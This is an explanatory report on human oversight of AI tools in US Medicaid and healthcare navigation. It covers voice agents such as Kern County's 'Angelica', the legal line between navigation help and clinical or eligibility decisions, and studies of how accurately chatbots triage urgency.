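# Human Oversight in AI-Assisted Healthcare Navigation: What Clinicians, Case Managers and Eligibility Workers Answer For

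## Who does what in healthcare navigation, and where AI tools are used

Healthcare navigation means helping people find, obtain and keep health care or health coverage. The help is mostly practical, such as explaining a letter from the insurer, finding a clinic that takes the patient's plan, booking a ride, or going through a renewal form with the patient. Other people, often at other organisations, decide what treatment the patient needs and whether the patient qualifies for coverage.

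In healthcare navigation, software now calls people, answers their questions, reads their documents and, in some programs, proposes the decision. The law and the professions still hold particular people and organizations responsible for the results, so anyone who sets up or evaluates such a service needs to know which decisions the software affects and who is responsible for each. In the United States, a large share of those decisions concern Medicaid.

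### Medicaid in outline

Medicaid is the public program that pays for health care and long-term care for about 81 million low-income Americans, according to *Medicaid 101*, from the health-policy research group KFF. The states and the federal government share the cost. Each state runs its own program within federal rules, so eligibility and covered services vary. About 78% of members belong to a managed care plan, an insurer that receives a fixed monthly payment per member. Forty states and Washington, D.C. have expanded Medicaid to nearly all adults under 65 with low incomes (up to $22,025 a year for a single person in 2026). Every state must cover nursing-home care, but most home care is optional for states. Five million people used home care through Medicaid in 2024.

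Medicaid members have to renew their coverage. States renew some people automatically, using data the agency already holds, and send the others a form. A 2025 federal law requires adults in the expansion group to renew every six months and, unless they are exempt, to show 80 hours a month of work or volunteering, or at least half-time school. The law set January 1, 2027 as the start, but in November 2026 the federal Medicaid agency moved the states' deadline to June 30, 2027 (News From The States, *States struggle to impose new Medicaid work rules, even with 6-month reprieve*, 2026). States can choose whether to use the delay, and *Medicaid recipients face uncertainty over timing of new work requirements* (PBS News, 2026) described members who do not know when the rule will apply to them. Nebraska started early, and *It's the Paperwork, Not the Work, Causing Enrollees To Lose Medicaid* (Galewitz,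 2026) found that people there were losing coverage because of the forms, which navigation is meant to prevent.

### The people

Job titles overlap and employers vary, but the usual division of powers in the United States looks like this.

| Role | Usual employer | What the person may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | Hospital, clinic or own practice | Diagnosis, urgency and treatment |
| Case manager | Hospital, health plan, county or community agency | What a person needs, which services to propose, when to follow up |
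| Navigator | Clinic, community organisation or health plan | How to help; nothing about care or coverage |
| Eligibility worker | State or county agency | Whether a person qualifies for coverage |
| Payer's medical reviewer | Health plan, or a firm under contract to it | Whether a requested service meets the payer's test of medical necessity |

Much of the difficulty arises because these people supply one another with evidence. The 2025 law exempts "medically frail" adults from the work requirement, including people with disabilities, substance use disorders and "serious or complex" medical conditions. An eligibility worker applies the exemption, but it depends on medical facts. *An Early Look at Policy Decisions as States Get Ready* (Tolbert, Diana and colleagues, 2026) surveyed Medicaid officials in the 43 jurisdictions that must impose the requirement. Thirty planned a process for getting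 confirmation from the treating provider when claims and other data could not show whether someone qualified. Fourteen planned to use health plans' case management data, so what a case manager records to arrange services may later count for or against the member's coverage.

Clinicians do not always know what the agency wants from them. Daniel Mintz of Code for America, a nonprofit that works on public benefits, told StateScoop, a news site on state government technology, that doctors may not clearly understand the exemption forms. He said they may not know, for example, whether a form calls for a diagnosis.

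Navigators are the hardest group to define because they come from many backgrounds and do many jobs. Some work for health plans. *CenCal Navigation Hub Helps At-risk Residents Keep Medi-Cal Coverage* (Mobley, 2026), a release for a plan in the Santa Barbara area, announces a hub for a local population where the new rules affect an estimated 44,000 people. The President's Cancer Panel, a federal advisory body, argues in *Promote Responsible Development and Use of Technology to Support Navigation* that technology should add to the contact between patients and their care teams and never replace it. The panel also wants navigators to help design the tools and be trained in them.

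Outside the United States, community health workers can have much more responsibility. Last Mile Health, which supports these workers in Africa, describes a worker in rural Ethiopia who may face a child with symptoms of both malaria and pneumonia and must choose the treatment. It cites a survey of more than 200 community health workers in 12 countries, a small sample for that many countries, in which 80% already used AI tools in their daily work. Half had received no training or only very brief training, and one in six did not feel confident about when to question or override the tool. A rule that forbids navigators to handle clinical matters makes sense in an American call centre, but it makes very little sense where community health workers have to choose treatments themselves.

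Eligibility workers spend much of their day moving between incompatible computer systems. In Route Fifty's *AI improvements to Medicaid must account for needs of eligibility workers* (2026), Mintz and his colleague Jennifer Thom describe them retyping data, reconciling records that list the same person's details in different formats, and explaining program rules to applicants. The work requirement gives them more to do. State officials in focus groups told Tolbert and colleagues that data matching might verify 60% to 80% of current members subject to the rule. Someone has to find and read other evidence for everyone else.

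The payer's medical reviewer, usually a nurse or a physician, works from a request and a set of records and may never speak to the patient. Much of the job is prior authorization, the approval a provider must get before giving certain services. Reviewers can generally approve requests on their own, but a denial on medical grounds requires a clinician with suitable expertise.

### What the tools do

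AI tools in this field differ most usefully in how close their output comes to a decision.

Outreach tools place calls and send texts, usually to remind someone of a deadline or book an appointment. Other tools answer questions. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *AI 101* (2025) lists round-the-clock chatbots, live translation and help with benefits among the administrative uses already in place. Drafting tools turn program jargon into plain language or summarise case notes. None of these tools is used to make decisions, but a wrong answer about a deadline can cause a person to lose coverage, as a wrong decision can. The Coalition for Health AI's *AI in Medicaid Enrollment* (2026) therefore calls for a clear path from the tool to a caseworker for complex situations.

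Document-reading tools copy facts from pay stubs, letters and forms into the fields of an application. Thom told Route Fifty that with such a tool, an eligibility worker's job "would shift from typing to verifying". A related technique, entity resolution, compares names, addresses and birth dates to work out which records belong to the same person. This is clerical work, but the eligibility worker decides the case using the file the software assembled, and a wrong match could put a stranger's wages in it.

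Flagging tools pick out cases for attention. Some search a member's past medical claims for diagnosis codes that suggest frailty. This search can't detect frailty in people who have no claims, so finding no codes isn't evidence that they are healthy. Officials warned Tolbert and colleagues that new applicants will have no claims, and that recently enrolled people will probably have none at their first renewal.

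Other tools propose the decision. A predictive model may give each case a score, and someone must choose the cutoff above which a person counts as eligible. Raising the cutoff reduces wrongful approvals but increases wrongful denials. Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* summarises an article in which Michelle Mello and Himaja Nagireddy argue that state programs, not the companies selling the software, should choose the cutoff.

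Payers also use AI in decisions about services. Medicare, the federal program mainly for people over 65, is testing AI in the prior authorization (preapproval) of several services. Officials say prior authorization can reduce fraud and contain costs, but *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports that doctors and patients called the trial so far "horrendous". In Medicaid, outsiders may not know that such a tool is in use. As of July 2025, fewer than a quarter of the responding states with managed care required plans to disclose AI use in prior authorization, according to KFF's *A View of Medicaid Today and a Look Ahead*.

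State Medicaid agencies were still cautious about AI in early 2026. Six of the 43 in the survey by Tolbert and colleagues planned to use it for the work requirement, and another 21 had not decided. Of the six, five wanted to use it to process documents and match data, four to support eligibility staff, three to deal with clients directly, and two to search claims codes.

### Angelica in Kern County

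Kern Family Health Care, a managed care plan in Bakersfield, California, uses a voice agent called "Angelica" to call members whose coverage under Medi-Cal, California's Medicaid program, is coming up for renewal. KFF Health News reported in *AI Is Being Used to Boost Medicaid Enrollment, but Not Without Concerns* (2026) that the plan had spent about $370,000 on the software, from the San Francisco startup Careforce, and that Angelica had made more than 800,000 calls to 387,000 members. Kern Family estimated that the same calls would have required 40 full-time workers and cost $2.4 million, and said that no employee had lost a job.

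The California Health Care Foundation's *How AI-Powered Outreach Is Helping Californians Keep Their Medi-Cal Coverage* describes what happens on a call with Angelica, which has access to the member's record. Angelica tells the member when coverage will expire and asks what has changed, such as the member's job or household size. It then directs the member to a web page for the missing details. If it cannot answer a question, it arranges a hand-over to the plan's staff or books a visit. Staff check the forms and pass them to the county, whose officials alone determine eligibility. When a member expresses dissatisfaction with Angelica, the platform alerts the plan, and staff can listen to the recording and call back.

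Reported renewal rates are very high. KFF Health News gives a rate of 94.9% for April 2026, and the California Health Care Foundation, which has invested $500,000 in Careforce, reports 96% for the first year, up from 38% before. But Kern's chief executive told KFF Health News that about 80% of enrollments had renewed automatically under pandemic rules and that this share then fell by half. The 38% may well be the share that renewed automatically. If so, it can't be compared with a figure that counts every renewal. Other things also changed. Kern Family now starts contacting members three months before coverage expires instead of one, and the county has stationed its own workers in the plan's building. Angelica probably helped, but these figures don't show how much.

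Medi-Cal pays Kern Family to cover its members, so Kern Family has its own interest in renewals, which is mostly good for eligible members. Mark Duggan, a Stanford economist, told KFF Health News about a long-standing fear that insurers in general could use such software to cherry-pick the patients they cover, but Duggan also thought Angelica could keep people from losing coverage. Unions worry about surveillance of workers and about savings taking priority over safety. Researchers worry about bias, privacy and transparency. Vanessa Barahona, a member who liked the service, took about a minute to realise that Angelica was not a person.

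The California Health Care Foundation reports that Kern Family has also begun using the software to schedule lab tests, yearly visits and cancer screenings. A member on a call about a mammogram is more likely to mention a symptom than a member on a call about a form.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

In a service like Kern's the word "responsible" can mean four things, and people slide from one to another without noticing.

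Doing a task means carrying it out, and Angelica makes the calls. Overseeing it means having real power to check, change, stop or refuse what the tool produces. At Kern, the people who adjust the program's settings and listen to its recordings come closest to that. Being accountable means owing an explanation, and a correction where one is due, to somebody entitled to ask. A spokesperson for California's Department of Managed Health Care told KFF Health News that plans must ensure their technology complies with state and federal rules, so Kern Family answers to the regulator even though Careforce built the software. Being liable means having a legal duty to pay for or repair harm. If a member lost coverage after a wrong answer from a voice agent, a court might have to examine the plan, the vendor and their contract, and the regulator's statement would not decide the outcome.

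Software can do the task, but nobody can call it before a regulator or collect damages from it. People can hold one kind of responsibility without the others. A supervisor may have the formal job of overseeing thousands of calls but only have time to hear twenty, and an executive may be accountable for calls that no human ever heard. Giving an employee the job of checking the tool does not by itself make that employee accountable or liable.

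### A renewal call

An invented case, set in 2027 in a state that already enforces the work requirement, brings the roles together. A 52-year-old woman has Medicaid through the expansion, so she is in the group that must renew every six months and show work or an exemption. (The *State Directory* on the advocacy site Positively Covered describes this group in California as adults aged 19 to 64 who qualified on income.) Her health plan's voice agent calls about the renewal and asks whether her job has changed. She says she stopped working because she is short of breath and can no longer manage at home.

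Her answer means a clinician has to judge how soon someone should see her and what is wrong, because breathlessness has many causes, some trivial and some dangerous within hours.

It also raises an eligibility question. She may fail the 80-hour test because she has stopped work, but her reason for stopping may exempt her. An eligibility worker at the public agency decides, perhaps with a form from her doctor. If she has not seen a doctor about her breathing, a search of her claims will find nothing about it.

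"Can no longer manage" might mean that she has stopped using the stairs or that she cannot wash or cook. A case manager would have to find out and, if she needs it, propose help at home, which the plan's medical reviewer may then have to approve.

The clinician, the eligibility worker and the case manager may work for three different organisations, and none of them is on the call. According to the California Health Care Foundation, Angelica hands members over to staff at Kern when it cannot answer a question, and an alert goes out when a member is dissatisfied. The woman in this case has not asked a question or complained. She has answered a routine question about her job, and a program designed for renewals could record "not working" and go on to ask about her household.

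## Separating navigation help from clinical decisions

A voice agent that calls people about renewals will eventually be told about a symptom, as the agent in the invented case was. Whoever sets up the service needs a test they can apply to each line of the script. One usable test is whether the output applies medical judgment to this person's symptoms, diagnosis, urgency or treatment. If it does, a clinician has to make the decision.

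Under this test, a sentence is clinical when it both takes medical knowledge to produce and is about a particular person. "Your appointment is at eight" isn't clinical because it takes no medical knowledge, and neither is "Cold air can set off asthma", which does take medical knowledge but isn't about anyone in particular. The designers' intentions don't affect the result, since a caller who hears "that can wait" will probably wait, even if the vendor sells the product as a scheduling tool.

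| What the caller hears | Side of the line | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The clinic opens at eight." | Navigation | No medical content |
| "Your plan pays for a ride to the clinic." | Navigation | A fact about coverage |
| "People with diabetes should have an eye exam every year." | Navigation | General advice, the same for everyone |
| "If this is an emergency, hang up and call 911." | Navigation | Every caller hears it, and the caller judges |
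| "You have diabetes and I see no eye exam this year. Shall I book one?" | Navigation, if clinicians approved the rule | Matches a record to a standing recommendation |
| "Do you have any pain or trouble breathing?" | Navigation, if the answer goes to a clinician | Collects facts without interpreting them |
| "The first opening is Monday." | Depends on what the caller has just reported | After a symptom, it works as advice to wait |
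| "You should see someone today." | Clinical | Urgency |
| "That sounds like your asthma." | Clinical | Diagnosis |
| "Use your inhaler again." | Clinical | Treatment |
| "You can wait until Monday." | Clinical | Urgency, and the caller bears the risk |

The eye exam reminder is close to the line between navigation help and a clinical decision. The tool reads a diagnosis in the record and compares a date with a recommendation for everybody with diabetes, so the clinicians who wrote the recommendation have already made the medical judgment. But if the member answers, "Good, because I haven't seen much out of my left eye since Tuesday," they have reported a symptom, and offering the next routine slot could be dangerous.

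Judgments about urgency are harder to keep out of navigation help than diagnosis or treatment advice. Developers can stop a scheduling tool from naming a disease or a dose, but every appointment has a date, and once a caller has mentioned a symptom, offering Monday implies that Monday is soon enough. "You should see someone today" is also a clinical judgment. It is usually safer, but it can send a person without a car to an emergency room unnecessarily.

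Asking questions can also be clinical work. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes the gap between a vague or understated complaint and a problem that a clinician can act on. It cites a classic outpatient study in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 of 80 new patients. A tool that chooses each question based on the last answer is taking a history. It has in effect begun to practise medicine, which goes much further than reading out a fixed list of questions for a nurse.

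### What people without a licence may do

Scope of practice is the set of acts that state law allows a particular licence holder to perform. Community health workers and patient navigators in the United States usually have no clinical licence. Many states certify community health workers, but the certificate does not entitle them to diagnose or judge urgency. In practice, they have the same limits as other unlicensed staff.

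Under section 1348.8 of California's Health and Safety Code (Justia, *2023 California Code*, 2023), unlicensed staff on health plans' telephone lines may ask callers questions on behalf of licensed staff. They may not use the answers to assess the caller's condition, give advice, or determine when the caller needs to be seen. A plan that offers telephone medical advice must also have a physician on call during all the hours it advertises and keep records of the advice for five years.

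Health Plan of San Joaquin's *Provider Education* (2021), a notice to doctors' offices, applies the same principle to a receptionist and a member with a fever. The receptionist may ask about the fever but may not judge whether it needs prompt attention. Even a licensed vocational nurse may only collect the data, because the licence does not cover triage, which is deciding how soon a patient needs care and at what level.

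Call centres worked out a practical way to separate navigation help from clinical decisions years ago. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2009) reported on a California regulator's review of a health plan's call centres, where unlicensed representatives answered the phone. The regulator gave weight to the fact that representatives had to identify themselves as unlicensed, that physicians were available at all times, and that scripts required representatives to forward a caller to a registered nurse if a question arose about the caller's medical condition.

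The California statute, last amended in 2016, refers to staff members and leaves open how it applies to software. A plan would still have trouble explaining to a regulator why its voice agent does what its receptionists may not. Software that transfers only the callers who seem seriously ill has also already sorted them by urgency. The old scripts avoid this by transferring everyone with a medical question, so that the nurse does the sorting.

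Some nurses want less separation. Luo and Lu (2026), in *Nurse-led digital triage and health literacy navigation*, want nurses to become navigators who explain the output of triage software to patients, override it where necessary and arrange what follows. They accept that large organisations may prefer a separate, nonclinical navigator, but argue that somebody who understands why the patient got a recommendation should coordinate the referral. That is sensible after a triage decision, but having nurses remind 387,000 people about a form would be expensive.

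### Device law and the person who can check

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be a device if its purpose is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets out the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

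1. It does not process or analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from diagnostic tests and sensors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

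An agent that gives medical advice to members fails the third condition, and a tool that gives it to an unlicensed navigator probably does too. The exemption depends on having a qualified person between the software and the patient, because patients can rarely check a medical recommendation themselves. *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026) reports that, in an August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA said generative AI tools for patients may need stricter controls because people without expertise are less able to recognise errors.

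The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. As Covington explains, the agency used to expect software to give professionals a list of options, but will now tolerate a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. It kept its restriction on time-critical decisions but moved it to the fourth condition, reasoning that a professional in a hurry may be unable to review the basis for the advice. So software for sorting emergencies may need FDA clearance even if a nurse operates it. The agency did not define "time-critical" and announced nothing new on symptom checkers or health chatbots for the public. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that existing policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers.

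Those policies are often lenient. The FDA lists types of software that may count as devices but for which it does not intend to enforce device requirements, because the risk is lower. One entry covers software that asks users about their symptoms and recommends a type of facility. Another covers symptom checklists that lead to advice on when to consult a professional. The FDA therefore does not intend to enforce its requirements against a questionnaire that uses answers in a way California prohibits for receptionists. The list doesn't change state law, so a health plan shouldn't treat it as permission. It is also unclear how far entries about checklists apply to a chatbot that can discuss any topic.

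The August 2026 paper may eventually change this, though it proposes no change of policy. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes two scales. The first runs from non-directive information, through information that directs action, to supervised and then fully autonomous action. The second measures the harm a wrong output could do. On the first scale, "the clinic opens at eight" is non-directive and "you can wait until Monday" directs action, a distinction close to the test above.

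### Laws against posing as a clinician

California's Assembly Bill 489, enacted in October 2025, bars AI systems from using terms that imply a licence or certificate in a health profession, according to Orrick's *California Enacts New Restrictions on Deceptive Use of Healthcare Licensing Terms* (2025). The ban applies to the companies that develop or deploy the system. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), which analysed the July 2025 version, applied the ban to the system's advertising and its "functionality", so it would cover what an AI agent says on a call as well as the wording of a brochure.

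Giving an AI agent a first name such as Angelica probably doesn't imply that it holds a licence, but calling it "Angelica, your care nurse" would. A law about titles does little to prevent an agent that truthfully describes itself as software from telling a caller to wait until Monday.

Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, also from 2025, restricts the activity itself by reserving therapy for licensed professionals. They may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling, but may not let it make therapeutic decisions independently or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. A navigation agent in Illinois can therefore book a therapy session but should not try to counsel the caller.

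### How well chatbots judge urgency

*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) cites a 2026 KFF poll in which 32% of American adults had used an AI chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was wanting to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider.

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for consumers in January 2026, on 60 clinician-written cases in 16 variants each. For each variant, it chose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department. In 33 of 64 answers about clear emergencies (52%), it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33. The answers mentioned a warning sign but discounted it, for instance because the patient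 was "still speaking in full sentences". In 128 answers about textbook emergencies such as stroke, ChatGPT Health missed none.

The 52% figure is less reliable than it looks. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that it rests on four case descriptions of two illnesses, and that the chatbot had to answer with a letter and could not ask questions. They gave the same cases to six models from early 2026: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the four emergencies, these models recommended too little urgency in 17% of answers in the original format and in 50% of free-text answers to the rewritten cases. Every free-text answer counted as a miss advised being seen the same day, which the scoring placed one level too low.

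The format matters a great deal, so the 52% isn't a reliable measure of how often chatbots miss emergencies. But with the original format, all the errors came from the asthma case that gave only symptoms and history, with no test results, and callers can seldom offer more than that.

Newer models still make this mistake. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 on 150 respiratory questions (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). Respiratory physicians graded the answers without knowing which model wrote them. On the 50 high-risk questions, ChatGPT recommended too little urgency in 8% of answers, Gemini in 16% and Grok in 22%. Stronger models have come out since July. The researchers also made a third of the questions emergencies, so the overall error rates would not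 apply to ordinary callers.

Other tests found mostly the opposite error, advice that was too urgent. In *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice* (April 2026), 88% of the models' mistakes were of this kind, and with an ordinary prompt the models recognised only 13% of the cases suitable for self-care. In one comparison in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-4o and GPT-5 recognised all 28 emergencies but chose the right triage level in only 42% and 46% of all trials. Recognising every emergency does not show that a model can triage well, because sending everyone to hospital would achieve the same result.

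One problem is that chatbots give advice too soon. Hua and colleagues gave 11 models the patient's information in stages and checked what each answer told the patient to do next. When the right step was to ask for more information, only 33.5% of answers stuck to asking, even when the models were instructed to be brief, safe and action-oriented. Told only "I feel dizzy", ChatGPT-5.5 gave self-care tips, then a long list of emergency signs, and only at the end asked the questions it needed to ask. An AI model helped construct the cases and also classified the answers, so the exact percentage may be off.

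These studies all tested models alone, but *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested people using them. The study gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by doctors, then asked what might be wrong and how they would respond, with five options ranging from self-care to an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

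| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots chose the level of care no better than the control group and were worse at naming a relevant condition. The transcripts help explain why. In 16 of 30 conversations read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of conversations, but users often failed to pick it out from the wrong ones. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to go to hospital and the other to lie down in a dark room.

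The three models date from 2024 and are several generations old. Current ones may be better at drawing people out, though the results from Hua and colleagues are not encouraging. Bean and colleagues also found that the models' results on exam questions and with simulated patients did not predict how real people would fare. A buyer who wants to know whether a tool gives safe advice on urgency should therefore ask for tests with people like its own members rather than rely on a vendor's benchmark score.

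### When the tool must stop

The rules and the studies together suggest the following triggers for a navigation tool. Nobody has tested them as a set.

| The caller | The tool |
|---|---|
| Reports any new or worsening symptom, for any reason | Reads the emergency message and transfers the call to a nurse |
| Mentions suicide or self-harm | Gives the 988 crisis line and brings in a trained person at once |
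| Asks whether or when to see someone | Transfers to a nurse before offering an appointment |
| Asks about starting, stopping or changing a medicine or oxygen | Transfers to a nurse or pharmacist |
| Asks what a diagnosis or test result means for them | Transfers to a nurse |
| Seems confused or too unwell to answer | Brings in a person at once |

The tool gives the same emergency message to every caller who mentions a symptom, so it does not have to decide whether the symptom is serious. SCAN Health Plan's *Office Management Triage Policy and Procedures* has a message of this kind, which tells callers with a life-threatening emergency to hang up and call 911 or go to the nearest emergency room.

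A caller who adds "my daughter thinks it's nothing" should still be transferred to the nurse. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added comments from family or friends who played down the symptoms, the share of recommendations that changed in borderline cases rose from 3.3% to 13.3%. Slightly more than half of all the changes were toward less urgent care, though most stayed within acceptable limits.

Suicide risk needs a fixed rule because chatbots have responded to it inconsistently. Ramaswamy and colleagues described to ChatGPT Health a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills. It displayed its crisis banner in all 16 answers when the description gave only symptoms, but in none of 16 when they added normal test results. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, from September 2026, 12 of 30 ChatGPT answers met physicians' standards for a complete crisis response, compared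 with 8 of 30 from Gemini and 4 of 30 from Doubao.

Triggers this broad will produce many unnecessary transfers. If one in fifty of the 800,000 calls made by Kern's agent turned up a symptom (an invented rate), nurses would have to take 16,000 calls, most of them about minor complaints. A plan has to hire enough nurses to take those calls, or the people transferred will wait in a queue.

Software can help the nurses with the sorting, provided a clinician decides. Knyahnytskyi, Eadie and colleagues (2025), in *Perceptions and insights*, describe a psychiatric clinic in Kingston, Ontario, where AI read patients' written accounts and questionnaires and suggested an urgency level and a course of care. A psychiatrist reviewed and confirmed every suggestion before it took effect. Patients who answered a survey liked getting care faster and thought the human check was important, but their answers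 don't show whether the clinician would catch a wrong suggestion.

### The case for letting the tool answer

A strict line between navigation help and clinical advice can leave people without guidance when they need it. Hua and colleagues cite a study of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot in which questions about personal symptoms increased in the evening and at night, when most clinics are closed. A person who is told "I can't give medical advice" at night still has to decide what to do, and people are bad at this without help. Participants in the trial by Bean and colleagues chose the right level of care only 43% of the time overall, and the control group also tended to underestimate how serious the scenario was.

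AI triage has also performed better in ordinary practice than laboratory tests might lead one to expect. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review from October 2026, found that tools recommended too little urgency in 2% to 17% of cases and too much in 8% to 29%. None of the reviewed studies reported serious harm from the AI's advice. If a tool is right most of the time, withholding its advice could plausibly hurt more people than its mistakes would, especially people who have no doctor to call.

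This is a good argument against banning symptom checkers but a much weaker one for letting a renewal agent give medical advice. An agent barred from this can still give general information, read the emergency message and connect the caller to a nurse. The caller loses the software's opinion on their own case, but access to such opinions did not improve people's choices in the trial by Bean and colleagues, at least with the models of 2024. A few studies without reported harm also can't rule out a rare disaster.

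The plan is in a different position from a person alone with a phone at night. It placed the call and can pay for a nurse line. If it wants software to advise members on urgency, it can set up a triage service, test it with real members and put clinicians in charge.

Where there is no clinician to transfer to, as in rural Ethiopia, the community health worker using the tool makes the decision, and the quality of the tool's advice matters most.

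### The caller who is short of breath

The woman in the invented case said she stopped working because of breathlessness. Xiao and colleagues explain that the right response to a respiratory symptom depends on when it started, how bad it is, what other symptoms and illnesses the patient has, and what is normal for that patient. The agent has almost none of this information, and gathering it is a clinician's job.

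An agent that says "You should see your doctor this week" is judging urgency. Saying "The first opening is Monday" has the same effect. The agent can ask "Are you having trouble breathing right now?" if it passes the answer to a nurse and transfers the call whatever the answer is. If it returns the caller to the renewal form when she says no, it has done triage, and people who have been breathless for weeks may well say no.

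"How many people live in your household?" has no medical content, but it may be the worst of these responses. Continuing with the form after she has reported a symptom implies that the symptom can wait, and she may take it that way. The test has to cover what the agent does next as well as what it says.

So the agent should stop the renewal, read the emergency message and connect her to a nurse on the same call. It should pass on her own words, because "not working, health reasons" would leave out what the nurse most needs to know. Booking a callback for the next morning would also amount to telling her to wait, so outside office hours the call has to go to a line that somebody answers.

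A live transfer also lets the nurse hear the woman speak. Luo and Lu describe Swedish nurses who lost their "clinical ear" for a caller's tone, breathing and hesitation when triage moved from the telephone to text. This nurse may notice that the woman has to stop for breath mid-sentence, and can decide whether she needs an ambulance, a same-day appointment or something less. Someone still has to call the woman back about her unfinished renewal before the deadline, and the nurse has no authority to decide whether the woman's breathing exempts her from the work requirement.

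## Separating navigation help from eligibility decisions

In the United States, only a public agency may decide whether the woman's breathing problems exempt her from the work requirement. But before it decides, other people and software fill in her form, read her documents and search her records, and a mistake in any of that work can make her lose coverage. Whoever sets up the service has to know which steps only help her apply and which are part of the decision.

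One way to tell navigation help from an eligibility decision is to check whether a step settles a question that coverage depends on. If it does, the step is part of the determination, the official decision on whether a person qualifies. Explaining a form or adding a pay stub to the file is not part of the determination, but choosing which of two pay stubs to believe is.

### An application and a renewal, step by step

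The table applies this test to the usual steps, adapted from the workflows in two guides by the Tiger Team on AI & Medicaid, a working group of the Coalition for Health AI. *AI for Medicaid Enrollment* covers new applications, and its companion, *AI for Medicaid Adjudication*, covers existing members. The coalition published both in May 2026.

| Step | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A navigator or chatbot explains the program | Help | The person still chooses whether to apply |
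| A helper fills in the form with the applicant | Help | The applicant supplies the facts and signs |
| Software copies a wage from a pay stub into the case record | Evidence-gathering | A worker can still compare the entry with the stub |
| The agency's system searches wage and citizenship records | Evidence-gathering | A mismatch only raises a question |
| The agency asks for a missing document | Evidence-gathering | The request starts a deadline but settles nothing yet |
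| A person or program chooses between conflicting figures | Determination | The choice can put the applicant over the limit |
| The agency applies the income limit, the work requirement and the exemptions | Determination | The result is coverage or no coverage |
| At renewal, the agency renews from data it already holds | Determination | The member does nothing, but the agency has found her eligible |
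| At renewal, the health plan phones about the form | Help | The plan cannot renew anyone |
| At renewal, the system closes a case because no form came back | Determination | Coverage ends, whether or not anyone looked at the file |

Gathering evidence most easily turns into making a decision when figures conflict. The 2026 income limit for a single adult is about $1,835 a month. Suppose an applicant's latest pay stub shows $1,900 for a month with overtime, while the state's wage records suggest $1,700. Software that reads the pay stub and copies the $1,900 into the file is gathering evidence. If it also overwrites the $1,700, it has in effect decided that the applicant is ineligible, and the worker who signs the decision may never learn about the lower figure.

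At renewal, unlike at application, the agency may determine eligibility before the member has heard anything, because it tries automatic renewal first. The members who need a navigator are those it can't renew automatically, who then get a form.

### What helpers may do

Federal Medicaid rules let states certify application assisters, who may explain coverage options, help people complete and submit forms, collect documents and deal with the agency on their behalf. Assisters may not decide who qualifies. The same limits make sense for software that does the same work.

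A navigator or chatbot can still do harm by predicting the decision. A navigator has no authority to deny an application, but a caller who hears "you earn too much" may believe it and never apply, so she gets no denial notice and has nothing to appeal. A navigator or chatbot can give the income limit and even do the calculation, as long as the caller also hears that the agency decides and that she can apply anyway.

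One of the Tiger Team's ideas for new applications is AI that predicts, before an application is submitted, whether the agency will be able to verify it, and asks for missing proof early. This could spare an applicant weeks of letters. But if the tool holds the application back until the proof arrives, it becomes a "gatekeeper", which the Tiger Team says AI should not be. The delay matters because the application date can affect when coverage starts.

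### What federal law reserves to the agency

The main federal rule, 42 CFR 431.10 (eCFR, *§ 431.10 Single State agency*, as of July 2026), makes a single state agency responsible for determining the eligibility of everyone who applies for or receives Medicaid. The agency may delegate this authority only to certain public bodies, such as the agency that runs cash assistance, the children's health insurance agency or the state's insurance exchange. That body must be a government agency that "maintains personnel standards on a merit basis", meaning it hires and promotes people under civil service rules. Merit staff are supposed to keep their jobs whichever party wins an election, and their pay does not depend on how many people they approve or turn away.

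The agency also has to oversee any body that makes determinations on its behalf, check for conflicts of interest and improper incentives, and withdraw that body's authority if necessary. So a state cannot hand determinations to a software company, a health plan or a community organisation, however good its tools are.

A less familiar part of the rule, which may matter more for AI, bars the agency from delegating the authority to develop or issue policies on program matters "to other than its own officials". If software approves every case it scores above 95%, whoever chose that cutoff has in effect set a policy on how much doubt the state will accept. The regulation therefore gives some support to Mello and Nagireddy's argument that states should choose the cutoff, although its drafters had offices and counties in mind and did not mention cutoffs.

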